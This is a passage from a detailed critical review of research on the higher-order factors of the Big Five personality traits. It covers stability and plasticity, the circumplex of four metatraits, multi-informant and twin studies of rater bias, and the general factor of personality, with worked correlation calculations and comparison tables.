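In a more recent example, Bednorz and Religa use stability and plasticity as a framework for thinking about the risk of Alzheimer's disease, and suggest that the metatraits may reflect shared systems for regulating stress and approaching rewards. The research they review consistently associates high neuroticism and low conscientiousness with greater risk, as we would expect if stability had an effect. But agreeableness, which is also part of stability, has only weak and inconsistent associations with the disease. A simpler explanation is that worry and poor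 health habits raise the risk separately. These results don't require a stability metatrait, though it may still be useful for suggesting what to study.

### Can a metatrait predict better than its traits?

Replication Index argues that no metatrait score can predict behaviour better than the traits that go into it. Adding extraversion and openness together discards what is specific to each, and the total doesn't show which trait was responsible for a prediction.

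The sum of two traits can't explain more of an outcome's variance than a regression that gives each trait its own weight, because those weights can be equal. Suppose that openness correlates .30 with some outcome, extraversion correlates -.15 with it, and the two traits correlate .25 with each other. Their sum will correlate .15 / √2.5, or about .09, with the outcome, and explain less than 1 percent of its variance. The regression will explain about 14 percent. If both traits instead correlate .20 with the outcome, the sum and the regression will each explain 6.4 percent.

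(This assumes that the researcher knows the best weights. In a small sample, chance distorts the estimated weights, and a plain sum may then do better when applied to new people.)

DeYoung's case for the metatraits rests on simplicity and theory rather than better prediction. In 2002 DeYoung and colleagues recommended the broadest level of description that sheds light on a question without hiding differences among the narrower traits. In the example where both traits correlate .20 with the outcome, one plasticity score is as informative as two trait scores and easier to think about. The theoretical reason, according to the DeYoung Personality Lab's website, is that traits that group together probably share some of their sources, and the broader trait reflects those sources. Someone who wants to know why extraversion and openness go together has to study what they share, even if that doesn't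 help predict anything.

Schimmack accepts that the question matters for theory, but doubts the metatraits on other grounds. Evidence that the metatraits predict outcomes such as conformity is not enough to show that they explain anything, because the Big Five traits would predict those outcomes anyway. Replication Index argues that researchers need to find the causes of the overlap among the traits, and that such causes have been hard to find.

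In their 2026 study, DeYoung and colleagues examined whether the correlations among the Big Five survive controls for bias and mixed items. They concluded that stability and plasticity are real tendencies whose causes deserve further research, so the study does not fill this gap. In *Stability and Plasticity*, a news item from DeYoung's university, Pham presents the study as strengthening theories that link traits to the brain. It does so only in that those theories would have nothing to explain if the correlations were artefacts. Evidence that the traits really overlap doesn't favour dopamine or serotonin over any other cause.

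### Four metatraits in a circle

The Polish psychologists Włodzimierz Strus and Jan Cieciuch accept stability and plasticity but add two more metatraits, integration and self-restraint. They arrange all four in a circle, which they call the circumplex of personality metatraits. Strus, Łakuta and Cieciuch (2021), in *Anankastia or Psychoticism*, describe both ends of each:

| Metatrait | High end | Low end |
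|---|---|---|
| Stability (alpha) | Calm, ethical, persevering | Aggressive, antisocial, easily frustrated |
| Plasticity (beta) | Exploring, confident, enthusiastic | Timid, submissive, apathetic |
| Integration (gamma) | Content, warm, effective | Distrustful, pessimistic, prone to psychological problems |
| Self-restraint (delta) | Controlled, perfectionistic, conventional | Impulsive, reckless, domineering |

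If plasticity is the horizontal axis of a graph and stability is the vertical axis, integration is the diagonal that runs towards people high on both. Self-restraint is the other diagonal, which runs towards people high in stability and low in plasticity. DeYoung and colleagues expected these stable but rigid people to be the most thorough conformists, and "conventional" describes them well.

In the simplest version of this geometry, the two extra metatraits contain no new information. If stability and plasticity are uncorrelated and on the same scale, integration is their sum divided by √2, and self-restraint is their difference divided by √2. The four metatraits are then four directions in a two-dimensional space. The correlations among the Big Five can't show which pair of directions is more fundamental, because analysts can rotate the factors from one pair to the other.

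The extra names may still be useful. Strus and colleagues applied the circle to personality disorders in samples of 242 and 355 adults. The two main diagnostic manuals each list five broad kinds of problem but differ in one. The World Health Organization's manual includes anankastia (rigid perfectionism), while the American manual includes psychoticism (eccentric and delusional thinking). Anankastia had a clearer position within the circle than psychoticism, and it behaved as the opposite of disinhibition. *Toward a Model of Personality Competencies Underlying Social and Emotional Skills* uses the circle to derive four broad competencies that schools might teach, including impulse control and assertiveness.

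The circle also suggests a different account of mental illness. Strus and colleagues link low stability to externalizing problems such as aggression, and low plasticity to internalizing problems such as anxiety and withdrawal. DeYoung's theory instead links high plasticity to externalizing problems, including delinquency and hyperactivity. Both could be right if people who combine low stability with high plasticity, the reckless end of self-restraint, have the most externalizing problems.

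Researchers disagree more sharply about neuroticism. In a revised version of the circle, Strus and Cieciuch moved it from stability to integration, halfway between stability and plasticity, so that calm people tend to be high in both. If that is right, emotional stability should correlate about as strongly with extraversion and openness as with agreeableness and conscientiousness. In Cheung's pooled version of Digman's tables, it correlated more strongly with agreeableness and conscientiousness than with either extraversion or openness. That favours Digman's original grouping, although the correlation between emotional stability and extraversion was the strongest between any stability trait and any plasticity trait. Moving neuroticism would also leave stability with only two traits, making it as hard to define as plasticity.

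## Do the two factors survive when several people rate the same person?

Suppose Maria calls her brother Tom outgoing and imaginative. Tom may really be both, or Maria's fondness for him may raise both ratings, which is called a halo effect. A second rater helps separate these explanations. If people whose relatives call them outgoing also tend to strike their colleagues as imaginative, the relatives' fondness can't explain the link between the two traits.

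A multi-informant study collects several people's ratings of the same person. The idea goes back to Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske, who in 1959 recommended measuring several traits by several independent methods and comparing the correlations within and between methods. In personality research, each rater usually counts as a method.

### The arithmetic of two raters

A rater's score on one trait is a sum like the ones in factor analysis, with halo added:

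score = loading × trait + halo + remainder

Maria's halo affects all five of her scores for Tom, but not his colleague's scores. If the two raters' biases are unrelated, only the traits can connect one rater's score on extraversion with the other's score on openness:

cross-rater correlation = first loading × trait correlation × second loading

Suppose that extraversion and openness truly correlate .30 and that every score loads .6 on its trait. An extraversion score from one rater and an openness score from another will then correlate .6 × .30 × .6, or about .11. When both scores come from the same rater, halo adds to that .11. If it adds .19, the scores will correlate .30, which happens to equal the true correlation even though nearly two-thirds of it comes from the rater.

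A cross-rater correlation of .11 is therefore much weaker than the correlation between the traits themselves. To recover the true correlation, researchers need the loadings, which they can estimate from how well raters agree about a single trait. A trait correlates perfectly with itself, so in this example two raters' extraversion scores correlate .6 × 1 × .6 = .36. Dividing the unrounded cross-rater correlation, .108, by .36 gives .30, the correlation between the traits.

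With three raters and five traits there are 15 scores and 105 correlations. Thirty of these are between different traits scored by the same rater, which halo can inflate. Fifteen are between two raters' scores on the same trait, and show how well the raters agree. The other 60, between different traits scored by different raters, are the ones that test Digman's factors. Researchers usually fit a model to all 105 at once. In this model, each trait is a factor behind the three raters' scores, and the parts of each rater's five scores that the traits don't explain can correlate with one another.

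### A study that found neither factor

In *Towards understanding assessments of the Big Five* (2004), Jeremy Biesanz and Stephen West analysed ratings of 256 students by the students themselves, a peer and a parent. Different traits correlated .30 on average when the same rater scored both, but .05 when a different rater scored each. None of the correlations among the five traits was significant in their model.

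The drop in the average correlation from .30 within a single rater's scores to .05 between raters is strong evidence that raters contribute much of the correlation. If the loadings are similar, the traits account for about .05 in both cases, so around five-sixths of the single-rater correlation came from the rater.

The average cross-rater correlation of .05 is weaker evidence against stability and plasticity, because it covers all ten pairs of traits. If the two metatraits are unrelated, they produce correlations only in the four pairs within Digman's groups. Suppose each of these four pairs correlates .30, the other six correlate zero, and all the loadings are .6. Each of the four would then correlate .30 × .6 × .6 = .108 across raters, and the average over all ten pairs would be 4 × .108 / 10, or about .04, so an average of .05 is what we would expect if Digman was right.

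The lack of any significant trait correlation is harder to explain away, but how strong this evidence is depends on the study's power, its chance of detecting a correlation that really exists. The table below shows rough calculations for 256 people with three raters each, using the usual 5 percent significance level. The last column assumes the four tests are independent.

| True trait correlation | Loading of each score | Chance of detecting one such correlation | Chance of missing all four |
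|---|---|---|---|
| .30 | .6 | 81% | 0.1% |
| .30 | .5 | 60% | 3% |
| .20 | .6 | 48% | 7% |
| .20 | .5 | 31% | 22% |

So the study is good evidence against four trait correlations of .30 or more. It can't rule out correlations of about .20, especially if the raters agreed poorly.

### 490 people and two questionnaires

Two years later DeYoung published *Higher-order factors of the Big Five in a multi-informant sample* (2006). The study used reports from four informants on each of 490 adults from the community, nearly twice as many people as the earlier study and one more rater for each. DeYoung defined each trait as what the four reports had in common. The traits still correlated, and they formed Digman's two groups.

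The raters had used two questionnaires. The Big Five Inventory consists of short phrases such as "Does a thorough job", while the Mini-Markers are single adjectives. Replication Index gives the results for plasticity:

| Questionnaire | Loadings on plasticity | Correlation between extraversion and openness |
|---|---|---|
| Big Five Inventory | .59 and .40 | .24 |
| Mini-Markers | .69 and .13 | .09 |
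| Both combined | not given | .22 |

There is hardly a plasticity factor on the Mini-Markers. One trait loads only .13 on it, which means they share less than 2 percent of their variance, so "plasticity" would be little more than another name for the other trait. The combined result is more favourable. DeYoung, who supplied it in a comment on Schimmack's post, explains that this analysis removed the variance specific to each questionnaire. If extraversion and openness overlapped only because of a quirk of the Big Five Inventory, their correlation should have fallen well below .24.

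If the four raters agreed at about .4, the standard error of each correlation would be roughly .06, so the .24 and .22 would be clearly above zero but the .09 would not.

DeYoung's study also shows that a single rater's scores can be misleading even when the correlation between them is about right. Replication Index reprints the correlations among the self-ratings on the Big Five Inventory. Extraversion and openness correlated .25 in these ratings, almost the same as the .24 estimated from what the four informants' ratings had in common. But self-ratings measure the traits imperfectly. If they loaded .7 on each trait, the traits would produce a correlation of only .7 × .24 × .7, or .12, in the self-ratings. The other half of the .25 would have to come from the way people rated themselves.

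Schimmack thinks psychologists have paid too much attention to DeYoung's study and too little to Biesanz and West's earlier one. By 2020, other papers had cited DeYoung's 389 times and Biesanz and West's about 100 times, a difference Schimmack attributes to confirmation bias. DeYoung replies that his study superseded the earlier one because it tested and supported a hypothesis about why the earlier one had not found the two factors.

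### Students in Germany and Turkey

*A multigroup multitrait-multimethod study in two countries* (Şimşek, Koydemir and Schütz, 2012) repeated the test with 151 German and 72 Turkish students. The students rated themselves on the Big Five Inventory and gave the email addresses of two people who knew them well. About two-thirds of these informants were close friends and the rest were relatives.

Şimşek and colleagues report every correlation between raters, so readers can check the two groups of traits without relying on a model. Each pair of traits has six cross-rater correlations in each country. For extraversion and openness, one of these is between a student's own extraversion score and the first informant's openness score. The first two columns of figures below show the average of the six for each country. The last column shows their estimate of the correlation between the traits themselves,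 based on both countries together.

| Pair of traits | Germany, across raters | Turkey, across raters | Estimated trait correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion, openness | .18 | .26 | .43 |
| Agreeableness, emotional stability | .27 | .40 | .53 |
| Agreeableness, conscientiousness | .16 | .36 | .38 |
| Conscientiousness, emotional stability | .11 | .23 | .28 |
| Extraversion, agreeableness | .07 | .12 | .17 |
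| Extraversion, emotional stability | .10 | .04 | .16 |
| Extraversion, conscientiousness | .02 | .02 | .01 |
| Openness, agreeableness | .05 | .03 | .09 |
| Openness, emotional stability | .04 | -.11 | .00 |
| Openness, conscientiousness | .02 | .02 | .02 |

(The Turkish figure of .40 assumes a misprint. Five of the six correlations between agreeableness and neuroticism are negative, and the sixth appears as .37 without a minus sign. Taken as printed, it would lower the average to .27.)

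In both countries, each of the four correlations within Digman's groups is higher than any of the six between them, though the German margin is tiny (.11 against .10). This is true of only one of the six tables that Cheung reprinted from Digman's studies. The German and Turkish correlations are also harder to attribute to halo, because each compares two different people's answers.

The ratings did contain some halo, though. Şimşek and colleagues conclude that the correlations among the Big Five "are not due to rating biases", which is too strong. In the German sample, extraversion and openness correlated .26 in the students' self-ratings and .47 and .45 in the two sets of informants' ratings, compared with .18 across raters. More than half of the informants' correlations therefore seems to come from the raters. In the Turkish sample, the average correlation within a rater was .32, not much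 higher than the .26 across raters.

### One factor or two?

Şimşek and colleagues then compared four models of the traits, all of which allowed for bias in each rater. The table shows each model's chi-square (lower means a better fit) and its degrees of freedom, which are the number of observed correlations and variances minus the number of parameters estimated.

| Model | Degrees of freedom | Chi-square, Turkey | Chi-square, Germany |
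|---|---|---|---|
| Five correlated traits | 55 | 57.8 | 74.1 |
| Five uncorrelated traits | 65 | 119.7 | 117.4 |
| Stability and plasticity | 60 | 63.8 | 75.2 |
| One general factor | 63 | 116.3 | 108.9 |

Forcing the five traits to be uncorrelated removes ten parameters and raises chi-square by 62 in Turkey and 43 in Germany. An increase of 18.3 would be significant, so the traits are clearly correlated. The two-factor model replaces the ten correlations with five parameters and raises chi-square by only 6 in Turkey and 1 in Germany, below the 11.1 needed for significance. Two factors therefore describe the correlations about as well as ten separate parameters do.

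The one-factor model does much worse. It replaces the ten trait correlations with five loadings, so it should have 60 degrees of freedom, like the two-factor model. The paper reports 63, which suggests that the analysts imposed three extra constraints, perhaps by making some loadings equal, but the paper mentions no extra constraints for this model.

The fit is suspicious as well. A general factor with five free loadings could reproduce all three correlations among the stability traits even if the loadings of extraversion and openness were zero. Those correlations are strong in Turkey, so even this solution should fit far better than a model with no correlations at all. But the printed chi-square is only 3.4 lower, so the table probably exaggerates how badly one factor fits.

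The general factor would still fit poorly without the constraints. The estimated correlations among the stability traits imply loadings of about .85 for agreeableness, .62 for emotional stability and .45 for conscientiousness. To match their correlations with agreeableness, extraversion would have to load about .20 and openness about .11. The model would then predict a correlation of .02 between extraversion and openness, but the estimate is .43. A single factor could match that estimate only if its predictions for other correlations were far off.

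These loadings also differ from those in earlier studies. Emotional stability had the highest loading in Digman's pooled tables, and Şimşek and colleagues report that it was dominant in DeYoung's 2006 study too. In their own study, agreeableness was dominant. They say that emotional stability had the lowest loading, but the trait correlations they report imply that conscientiousness did. Either way, the grouping of the three traits seems more reliable than the choice of any one as the best marker of what they share.

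The study's main weakness is its small sample. The first model has 65 parameters to estimate, and the Turkish sample had only 72 people. When Şimşek and colleagues analysed the two countries together, the Turkish self-ratings of neuroticism had a loading above 1, the same kind of impossible value found in Digman's model, and they added a constraint to remove it. The correlation of .43 between extraversion and openness is also imprecise. Its 95 percent confidence interval is roughly .25 to .61, and the interval for DeYoung's .24 on the same questionnaire is about .12 to .36. Both results are consistent with a true correlation near .30.

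The importance of plasticity depends heavily on where in that range the correlation falls. With equal loadings, plasticity accounts for 43 percent of the variance in each trait if the correlation is .43, but only 22 percent if it is .22, DeYoung's combined estimate. In the comment on Schimmack's post, DeYoung concedes that the metatraits are weak factors compared with the Big Five.

### Does poor agreement explain the conflict?

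DeYoung attributes Biesanz and West's result to a questionnaire on which raters agreed poorly, and argues in the 2006 paper that single adjectives are especially likely to cause this. A word like "deep" leaves each rater to decide what it means, while "Is curious about a number of things" is more definite. As DeYoung predicted, raters agreed less on the Mini-Markers than on the Big Five Inventory, and the traits correlated less and grouped less clearly on the Mini-Markers.

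The explanation in a review that DeYoung later posted on Replication Index is that low agreement "presumably attenuated their latent correlations", meaning the correlations between the traits themselves rather than between the raters' scores. But according to the formula above, low agreement should not affect these. If every loading falls from .7 to .5, a trait correlation of .30 produces a cross-rater correlation of .075 instead of .147. Agreement on each trait also falls, from .49 to .25, so dividing the cross-rater correlation by the agreement still gives .30.

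The Turkish data allow a small test of this, because some pairs of raters agreed much better than others. The third column below shows the average cross-rater correlation for the four pairs of traits within Digman's groups, with the missing minus sign again restored.

| Pair of raters | Average agreement on the same trait | Average correlation within Digman's groups | Second figure divided by first |
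|---|---|---|---|
| Student and first informant | .52 | .30 | .57 |
| Student and second informant | .71 | .37 | .53 |
| Both informants | .48 | .26 | .54 |

The raters who agreed best also produced the highest correlations between different traits, but the ratio between the two hardly changed. In this sample, poor agreement lowered the raw correlations but not the estimated relations between the traits. The three ratios are so close partly by luck, since there were only 72 students. The German sample can't provide a second test, because agreement there was between .51 and .53 for every pair of raters.

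Low agreement makes the estimate less precise. In the power calculations, reducing the loadings from .6 to .5 lowers the chance of detecting a trait correlation of .30 from 81 to 60 percent. That could help explain why Biesanz and West found nothing significant. It doesn't explain why DeYoung's estimate for extraversion and openness was .09 on one questionnaire and .24 on the other, although the same people filled in both.

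A more charitable version of DeYoung's explanation is that when raters understand an adjective differently, they agree on only part of the trait. For example, four raters might agree about whether someone is artistic but not about whether that person is curious. The openness factor would then mostly measure artistic interest, which may be less correlated with extraversion. This would lower the latent correlation because of what the questionnaire measured, not because of agreement itself.

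DeYoung's other explanation is that the Mini-Markers are biased against the metatraits, because Gerard Saucier, who constructed them, deliberately kept the correlations among the five scales low. This fits the .09 well. But it also means DeYoung's comparison can't show whether adjectives are worse than phrases, because the two questionnaires differ in both format and purpose. A cleaner test would give the same raters adjectives and phrases with the same content.

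It is also unclear which questionnaire is biased. Saucier may have removed a real overlap between extraversion and openness, or the Big Five Inventory may contain items that mix the two traits and create a false overlap. Having more raters answer the same items would not settle this.

### Biases that raters share

The multi-informant method assumes that one rater's bias is unrelated to another's, which could easily be false. Two friends may have talked about the student they are rating, or all the raters may be impressed by the student's good looks. The students in Germany and Turkey also chose their own informants, and people probably don't choose someone who dislikes them.

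Still, shared halo is unlikely to explain the two groups of traits. Suppose every scale loads .4 on halo and two raters' halos correlate .5, which is high. Shared halo would then add .4 × .5 × .4, or .08, to every cross-rater correlation, including the six between Digman's groups. But those six average only .05 in Germany and .02 in Turkey. Unless something else lowers them, shared halo can't have added much more than that to the four correlations within the groups, which average .18 in Germany and .31 in Turkey.

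In Germany, the informants may have shared an overall impression of the students that the students did not share of themselves. Two informants' scores on traits from different groups correlated .10 on average, compared with .03 for a student and an informant. In Turkey both figures were about .02. Leaving out the comparisons between informants makes little difference to plasticity, and extraversion and openness still correlate .16 in Germany and .27 in Turkey when one rater is the student.

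The Turkish students' agreeableness scores correlated .83 with those from their second informants. The scales' reliabilities in Turkey were between .74 and .85, so two independent raters could hardly have agreed more closely. Some of these students may have discussed their answers with the informant. The first informants agreed with the students much less, but their ratings show the same groups of traits, so the result doesn't depend on the second informants' ratings.

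Stereotypes are a more serious problem than halo, because two raters can hold the same stereotype without knowing each other. Suppose extraversion and openness are unrelated, but people assume that anyone outgoing is also imaginative. Each rater adds .2 to a person's openness score for every standard deviation of extraversion they see. If two raters' extraversion scores correlate .49, the first rater's extraversion score will correlate about .2 × .49, or .10, with the second rater's openness score, because both raters see the same real extraversion and the second lets it affect the openness ratings.

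Unlike halo, a stereotype of this kind can link some traits and not others, so it could produce Digman's groups. Adding raters would help only if some of them didn't share the stereotype. Tests of behaviour might help, since the number of unusual uses someone can think of for a brick doesn't depend on anyone's idea of what extraverts are like.

### What only one rater sees

The method can also have the opposite problem of discarding real information. If Tom is talkative and full of ideas at work but quiet at home, his colleague and his sister will rate him differently, and both will be right. A multi-informant model attributes whatever their ratings don't share to the individual raters, so researchers may dismiss accurate differences as bias.

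DeYoung raised this objection in the reviews posted on Replication Index. The manuscript, later published by Anusic and colleagues, had attributed 60 to 80 percent of the correlations in a single rater's scores to that rater's biases. DeYoung said this was probably an overestimate and cited studies in which several raters together predicted outcomes better than one. If each rater improves the prediction, some of what only one rater sees must be accurate.

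The same caution applies to the estimate of five-sixths for Biesanz and West's students. Parents and peers see a student in very different settings, so some of the difference between .30 and .05 may be real behaviour that only one of them observed. But this possibility doesn't establish that correlations found only within raters reflect real behaviour. They could also come from halo, and we can't tell which from the ratings alone.

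Henry, Wood and colleagues call correlations between scales from a single source "uninterpretable" as estimates of how much the scales overlap, and they describe a model that adjusts the correlations for error and bias. The model uses agreement between raters and test-retest data, in which the same people answer twice. The second set of answers helps separate random error from a rater's lasting opinions. If Maria gives Tom the same scores a month later but the colleague's scores differ from hers, carelessness is not the reason for the disagreement.

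### Larger collections of data

The three studies together cover 969 people, and only DeYoung's has more than 256. *Separating Method Factors and Higher Order Traits of the Big Five*, by Chang, Connelly and Geeza, is a meta-analysis of many multi-informant studies. According to Şimşek and colleagues, Chang and colleagues concluded that raters affect the correlations among the Big Five but that the traits are not independent. Chang and colleagues also found that two higher-order factors fitted better than one. DeYoung considers the meta-analysis much more extensive evidence than the 2006 study.

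DeYoung's reviews mention another multi-informant study that found both factors and a significant genetic basis for them. The same genes can affect two raters' opinions only through the person they are rating, so this is evidence against a purely rater-based explanation. It doesn't rule out mixed items as an explanation, because a gene that affects only extraversion would also affect answers to any openness item that partly measures extraversion.

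## Is there a general factor above stability and plasticity?

In 2007 the psychologist Janek Musek proposed that a single broad trait lies above stability and plasticity. He called it the Big One, and most researchers now call it the general factor of personality. He argued that stability and plasticity correlate, which a shared cause would explain. In 2008 J. Philippe Rushton and Paul Irwing reported the same correlation in two earlier meta-analyses, one of them Digman's. Musek's *Dimensional Structure of Personality and Beyond* (2017) counts more than 100 articles about the idea within five years.

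Defenders of the general factor often describe it as social effectiveness, or skill in getting on with people. In *Is there a Meaningful General Factor of Personality?*, Van der Linden, Dunkel and Wu (2021) weigh this view against the possibility that the factor is an artefact.

The proposed hierarchy requires stability and plasticity to be correlated, because a general factor would otherwise have nothing to explain. The correlation must also be well below 1, or the two metatraits would be a single trait.

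### One correlation for two loadings

Even a clear correlation between stability and plasticity can't establish a general factor, because one correlation can't determine the loadings of both on that factor. The same problem applies to plasticity, which itself has only two traits.

Rushton and Irwing's analysis assumed that stability and plasticity load equally on the general factor. The loadings, which were between .63 and .67, are therefore just the square roots of the correlations between the two factors, about .40 to .45, and add no information beyond them. A correlation of .45 is equally consistent with loadings of 1 for stability and .45 for plasticity, in which case the general factor would be the same as stability.

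The correlation between stability and plasticity can't show that a third trait exists above them. Stability might make people more willing to explore, as DeYoung and colleagues suggested in 2002, and that would produce a correlation without a higher factor. A halo effect in the ratings would also produce one.

One way around the problem is to fit a general factor directly to the Big Five, without the metatraits. The data could contradict this model. If one factor were the only reason that four traits correlated, the correlation between extraversion and openness times the correlation between agreeableness and conscientiousness would equal the product of the four traits' loadings on that factor. The correlation between extraversion and agreeableness times the correlation between openness and conscientiousness would equal the same product. In Cheung's pooled version of Digman's tables, the first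 result is .42 × .36, or .15, which is more than ten times the second, .10 × .14, or .014.

A general factor therefore can't replace stability and plasticity in Digman's data. It could still exist above them, but the only evidence for it there is the correlation between the two.

### The correlation in one person's ratings

Musek (2017), in *GFP in the Cross-Cultural Context*, collected 12 tables of correlations among the Big Five, almost all from self-ratings. He extracted the first principal component from each table, which is the weighted sum of the five scores that captures the most variance. It accounted for 37 to 55 percent of the variance.

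These percentages are less impressive than they sound, because the size of the first component mostly reflects the average correlation among the scales, whatever produced it. With five scales, the first component would account for 20 percent of the variance if the scales were uncorrelated, and for (1 + 4 × .30) / 5, or 44 percent, if every pair correlated .30.

Musek's tables are more useful for estimating how strongly the two metatraits correlate. One of them compares the average scores of 56 nations, so it isn't about individuals. In the other 11, the three stability traits correlate .34 with one another on average, extraversion and openness correlate .37, and the six correlations between the two groups average .25. Dividing the last figure by the square root of the product of the first two gives a rough estimate of the correlation between stability and plasticity:

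.25 / √(.34 × .37) = about .7

(The same shortcut gives .35 for Digman's pooled tables, where Cheung's full model gave .36.)

A correlation of .7 between stability and plasticity would favour a general factor, but estimates range from .40 in a study of 212 Americans and Koreans to slightly above 1, an impossible value, in an internet sample of 51,140 people. The traits hardly form two groups in the internet sample. Extraversion, a plasticity trait, correlated .47 with agreeableness, a stability trait, and only .24 with openness, the other plasticity trait.

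Musek's other 2017 chapter gives a better idea of what the general factor in self-ratings consists of. It covers 32 scales that nearly 5,000 American adults completed, including the Big Five and measures of well-being, mood and coping. The first factor accounted for 30 percent of the variance. These were some of the loadings:

| Scale | Loading on the first factor |
|---|---|
| Self-acceptance | .86 |
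| Feeling in control of one's surroundings | .83 |
| Self-esteem | .82 |
| Extraversion | .57 |
| Neuroticism | -.55 |
| Openness | .53 |
| Conscientiousness | .48 |
| Agreeableness | .34 |

Musek interprets this as a very broad factor of personality that includes the general factor in the Big Five. But the scales with the highest loadings all measure how favourably people see themselves. Differences in self-regard would probably produce similar loadings even if the Big Five were unrelated.

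When Musek extracted three factors instead, the second resembled plasticity, with loadings of .71 for openness and .46 for extraversion. Stability did not appear, as neuroticism loaded mainly on the first factor, agreeableness mainly on the third, and conscientiousness only weakly on all three. The analysis included too many well-being scales to be a fair test of stability, but it illustrates how heavily the highest-level factors depend on which scales researchers include.

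### Halo, alpha and beta in one model

Anusic and colleagues built a model in which a person's score on each trait has two shared sources, the metatrait and the rater's halo. For two of the traits it looks like this:

agreeableness score = loading × alpha + loading × halo + remainder

extraversion score = loading × beta + loading × halo + remainder

In the simplest version of such a model, alpha and beta are unrelated and halo has the same loading on every scale. Any correlation between an alpha trait and a beta trait must then come from halo. In Musek's 11 samples those correlations average .25, so halo would load .5 on each scale. It would also add .25 to the correlations within each group, which average .34 for the alpha traits and .37 for the beta traits. That leaves only .09 for alpha to explain and .12 for beta. In Digman's pooled tables, the correlations between the groups average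 only .14, which leaves about .25 for alpha and .28 for beta.

When all the ratings come from one rater, a halo factor of this kind is mathematically identical to a general factor of personality. Musek and a critic could fit the same model to the same data and disagree only about what to call the factor.

Ratings from several people can help distinguish the two interpretations. In a multi-rater version of the model, each rater has a separate halo factor, and the analyst checks whether these factors correlate, as they should if they reflect a real general factor.

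Anusic and colleagues ran four analyses of this kind and found that raters agreed moderately about stability and plasticity, but that each rater's halo, the general favourableness of their answers, was mainly unique to that rater. This is direct evidence against treating the general factor in one person's ratings as a trait of the person rated. The agreement between raters is also better evidence for stability and plasticity than a single rater can provide, because the model had already removed each rater's halo.

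In their later studies, halo in self-ratings correlated highly with an established measure of flattering self-description and was closely related to self-esteem. It was also stable when people answered again after a short interval, so it is not a passing mood or careless answering. We would expect either halo or a trait to produce a stable general factor in self-ratings, so the stability that defenders of a trait might cite does not favor their explanation.

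According to Replication Index (2019), including the two metatraits along with halo was a compromise that followed DeYoung's reviews of the manuscript. But Schimmack and DeYoung agree about the general factor. Schimmack argues that DeYoung's 2006 study of four informants had already shown that other people don't share a rater's overall impression, and that Anusic and colleagues replicated the result in several data sets.

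One weakness of the model is that it allows for only one kind of favourable bias in each rater. Some people exaggerate how bold and clever they are, which would raise their extraversion and openness scores together. Others exaggerate how kind and dutiful they are, which would raise agreeableness and conscientiousness. Research on self-enhancement has found roughly these links, with beta related mostly to the first kind of exaggeration and alpha to the second. A single rater's answers could therefore contain a false alpha and a false beta even after the analyst removed a general halo. This problem is less serious for the part of alpha and beta on which raters agreed, unless they exaggerated the same qualities in the same people.

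At least one multi-rater study supports a general factor. In *A General Factor of Personality from Multitrait-Multimethod Data and Cross-National Twins*, Rushton and colleagues (2009) reported one in a sample of Italian school students, using ratings from the students, their teachers and their parents. This is a real counterexample to the multi-rater studies that went against the general factor, though raters may influence one another unusually often in schools, where teachers know which students do well and tell the parents.

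### Evidence from twins

Twin studies are another way to look for shared causes. Each twin rates their own personality, and the researcher correlates one twin's extraversion with the other twin's openness, then compares identical twins with fraternal ones. If the correlation is, say, .12 in identical pairs and .06 in fraternal pairs, some of the genes that affect extraversion probably affect openness too. One twin's passing mood can't produce this result, because the two scores come from different people.

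Jang, Livesley and colleagues (2006) applied this approach to Digman's factors in *Behavioral genetics of the higher-order factors of the Big Five*. According to Şimşek and colleagues' summary, the two factors existed and were stable across three culturally diverse samples.

Bias in self-description may be heritable. If genes affect how generously people describe themselves, identical twins will resemble each other in this bias as well as in personality, and one twin's extraversion score will correlate with the other's openness score even if the traits are unrelated. The same problem affects twin studies of the general factor. Musek cites one that put its heritability at .82, though the passage he quotes from it attributes only half of the variance to genes. Even if one of these figures is right, we can't tell from it whether the genes affect personality or self-description.

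In *Substance and Artifact in the Higher-Order Factors of the Big Five* (2008), Robert McCrae and colleagues compared models in which the correlations among the Big Five came from alpha and beta ("substance") with models in which they came from bias ("artifact"). They reanalysed cross-national twin data and American studies in which other people rated the participants, and they added new data from German twins with more than one source of ratings. The artifact models fit better by RMSEA in every analysis, and models that included both substance and artifact fit slightly better still.

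McCrae and colleagues found some support for the metatraits but attributed more of the pattern to bias. They concluded that people looking for the biology of personality would do better to study the five traits and their narrower components, especially if they had only one source of ratings.

DeYoung has cited the study by McCrae and colleagues as finding no correlation between the metatraits, while Şimşek and colleagues have cited it as finding a fairly strong one. McCrae and colleagues fitted several models to several data sets, so the two citations may refer to different analyses. Neither citation is a good reason to count the study for or against a general factor.

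### What happens when the studies are combined?

Chang and colleagues' meta-analysis favoured two metatraits over one general factor. However, they also found that stability overlapped heavily with emotional stability, and plasticity with extraversion, so each metatrait might be little more than its strongest trait with a broader name.

A 2013 meta-analysis examined the general factor by combining self-ratings with ratings by other people in 56 samples totaling 11,941 people. A model that ignored rater bias fitted very badly (CFI = .60). A model that let each rater's scores share bias had a CFI of .997, and in it the correlations among the five traits averaged only .12.

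Stability and plasticity correlated .33 in these data. With equal loadings, each metatrait would load √.33, or .57, on a general factor, not far below Rushton and Irwing's .63 to .67. But the individual traits had much lower loadings on the general factor. Emotional stability loaded .70 on stability, so its loading on the general factor was .70 × .57 = .40. Agreeableness loaded only .30 on stability, so its loading on the general factor was .30 × .57 = .17. The general factor therefore accounted for 16 percent of the variance in emotional stability and 3 percent in agreeableness, which is too little for it to be "good personality" in general.

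The most informative part of the analysis concerned how long the raters had known the people they rated. Someone who barely knows a person has to fill the gaps with assumptions. In studies of photographs, for example, people who look agreeable also strike strangers as somewhat open, conscientious, extraverted and calm. The general factor should become clearer as raters get to know someone if it is a real trait, and fade if it comes from such assumptions.

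Stability and plasticity correlated .57 in samples where the raters had known each other for three years or less, but only .24 in samples with longer acquaintance. The estimated correlation fell from .54 after one year of acquaintance to .11 after 20, which was not significantly different from zero. Agreement about the individual traits rose with length of acquaintance, so the long-standing acquaintances were not simply worse raters.

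This comparison has a weakness because it used different raters for each length of acquaintance. Many who had known each other for a long time were probably spouses or relatives, while the others included strangers and new roommates. A study that followed the same raters for several years would be more convincing. Still, it is hard to explain why a real general factor would be easiest to see in ratings by strangers.

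The table compares estimates of the correlation from one rater with estimates from several.

| Data | Raters of each person | Correlation between stability and plasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Digman's 14 tables, as Cheung pooled them | One | .36 |
| Rushton and Irwing's two meta-analyses | One | About .40 to .45 |
| DeYoung and colleagues' 2002 students | One | .45 |
| DeYoung and colleagues' 2002 community sample | One | .53 |
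| Musek's 11 samples of individuals | Mostly one | About .7 |
| 56 combined samples | Self and others | .33 |
| The same, known for three years or less | Self and others | .57 |
| The same, known for longer | Self and others | .24 |
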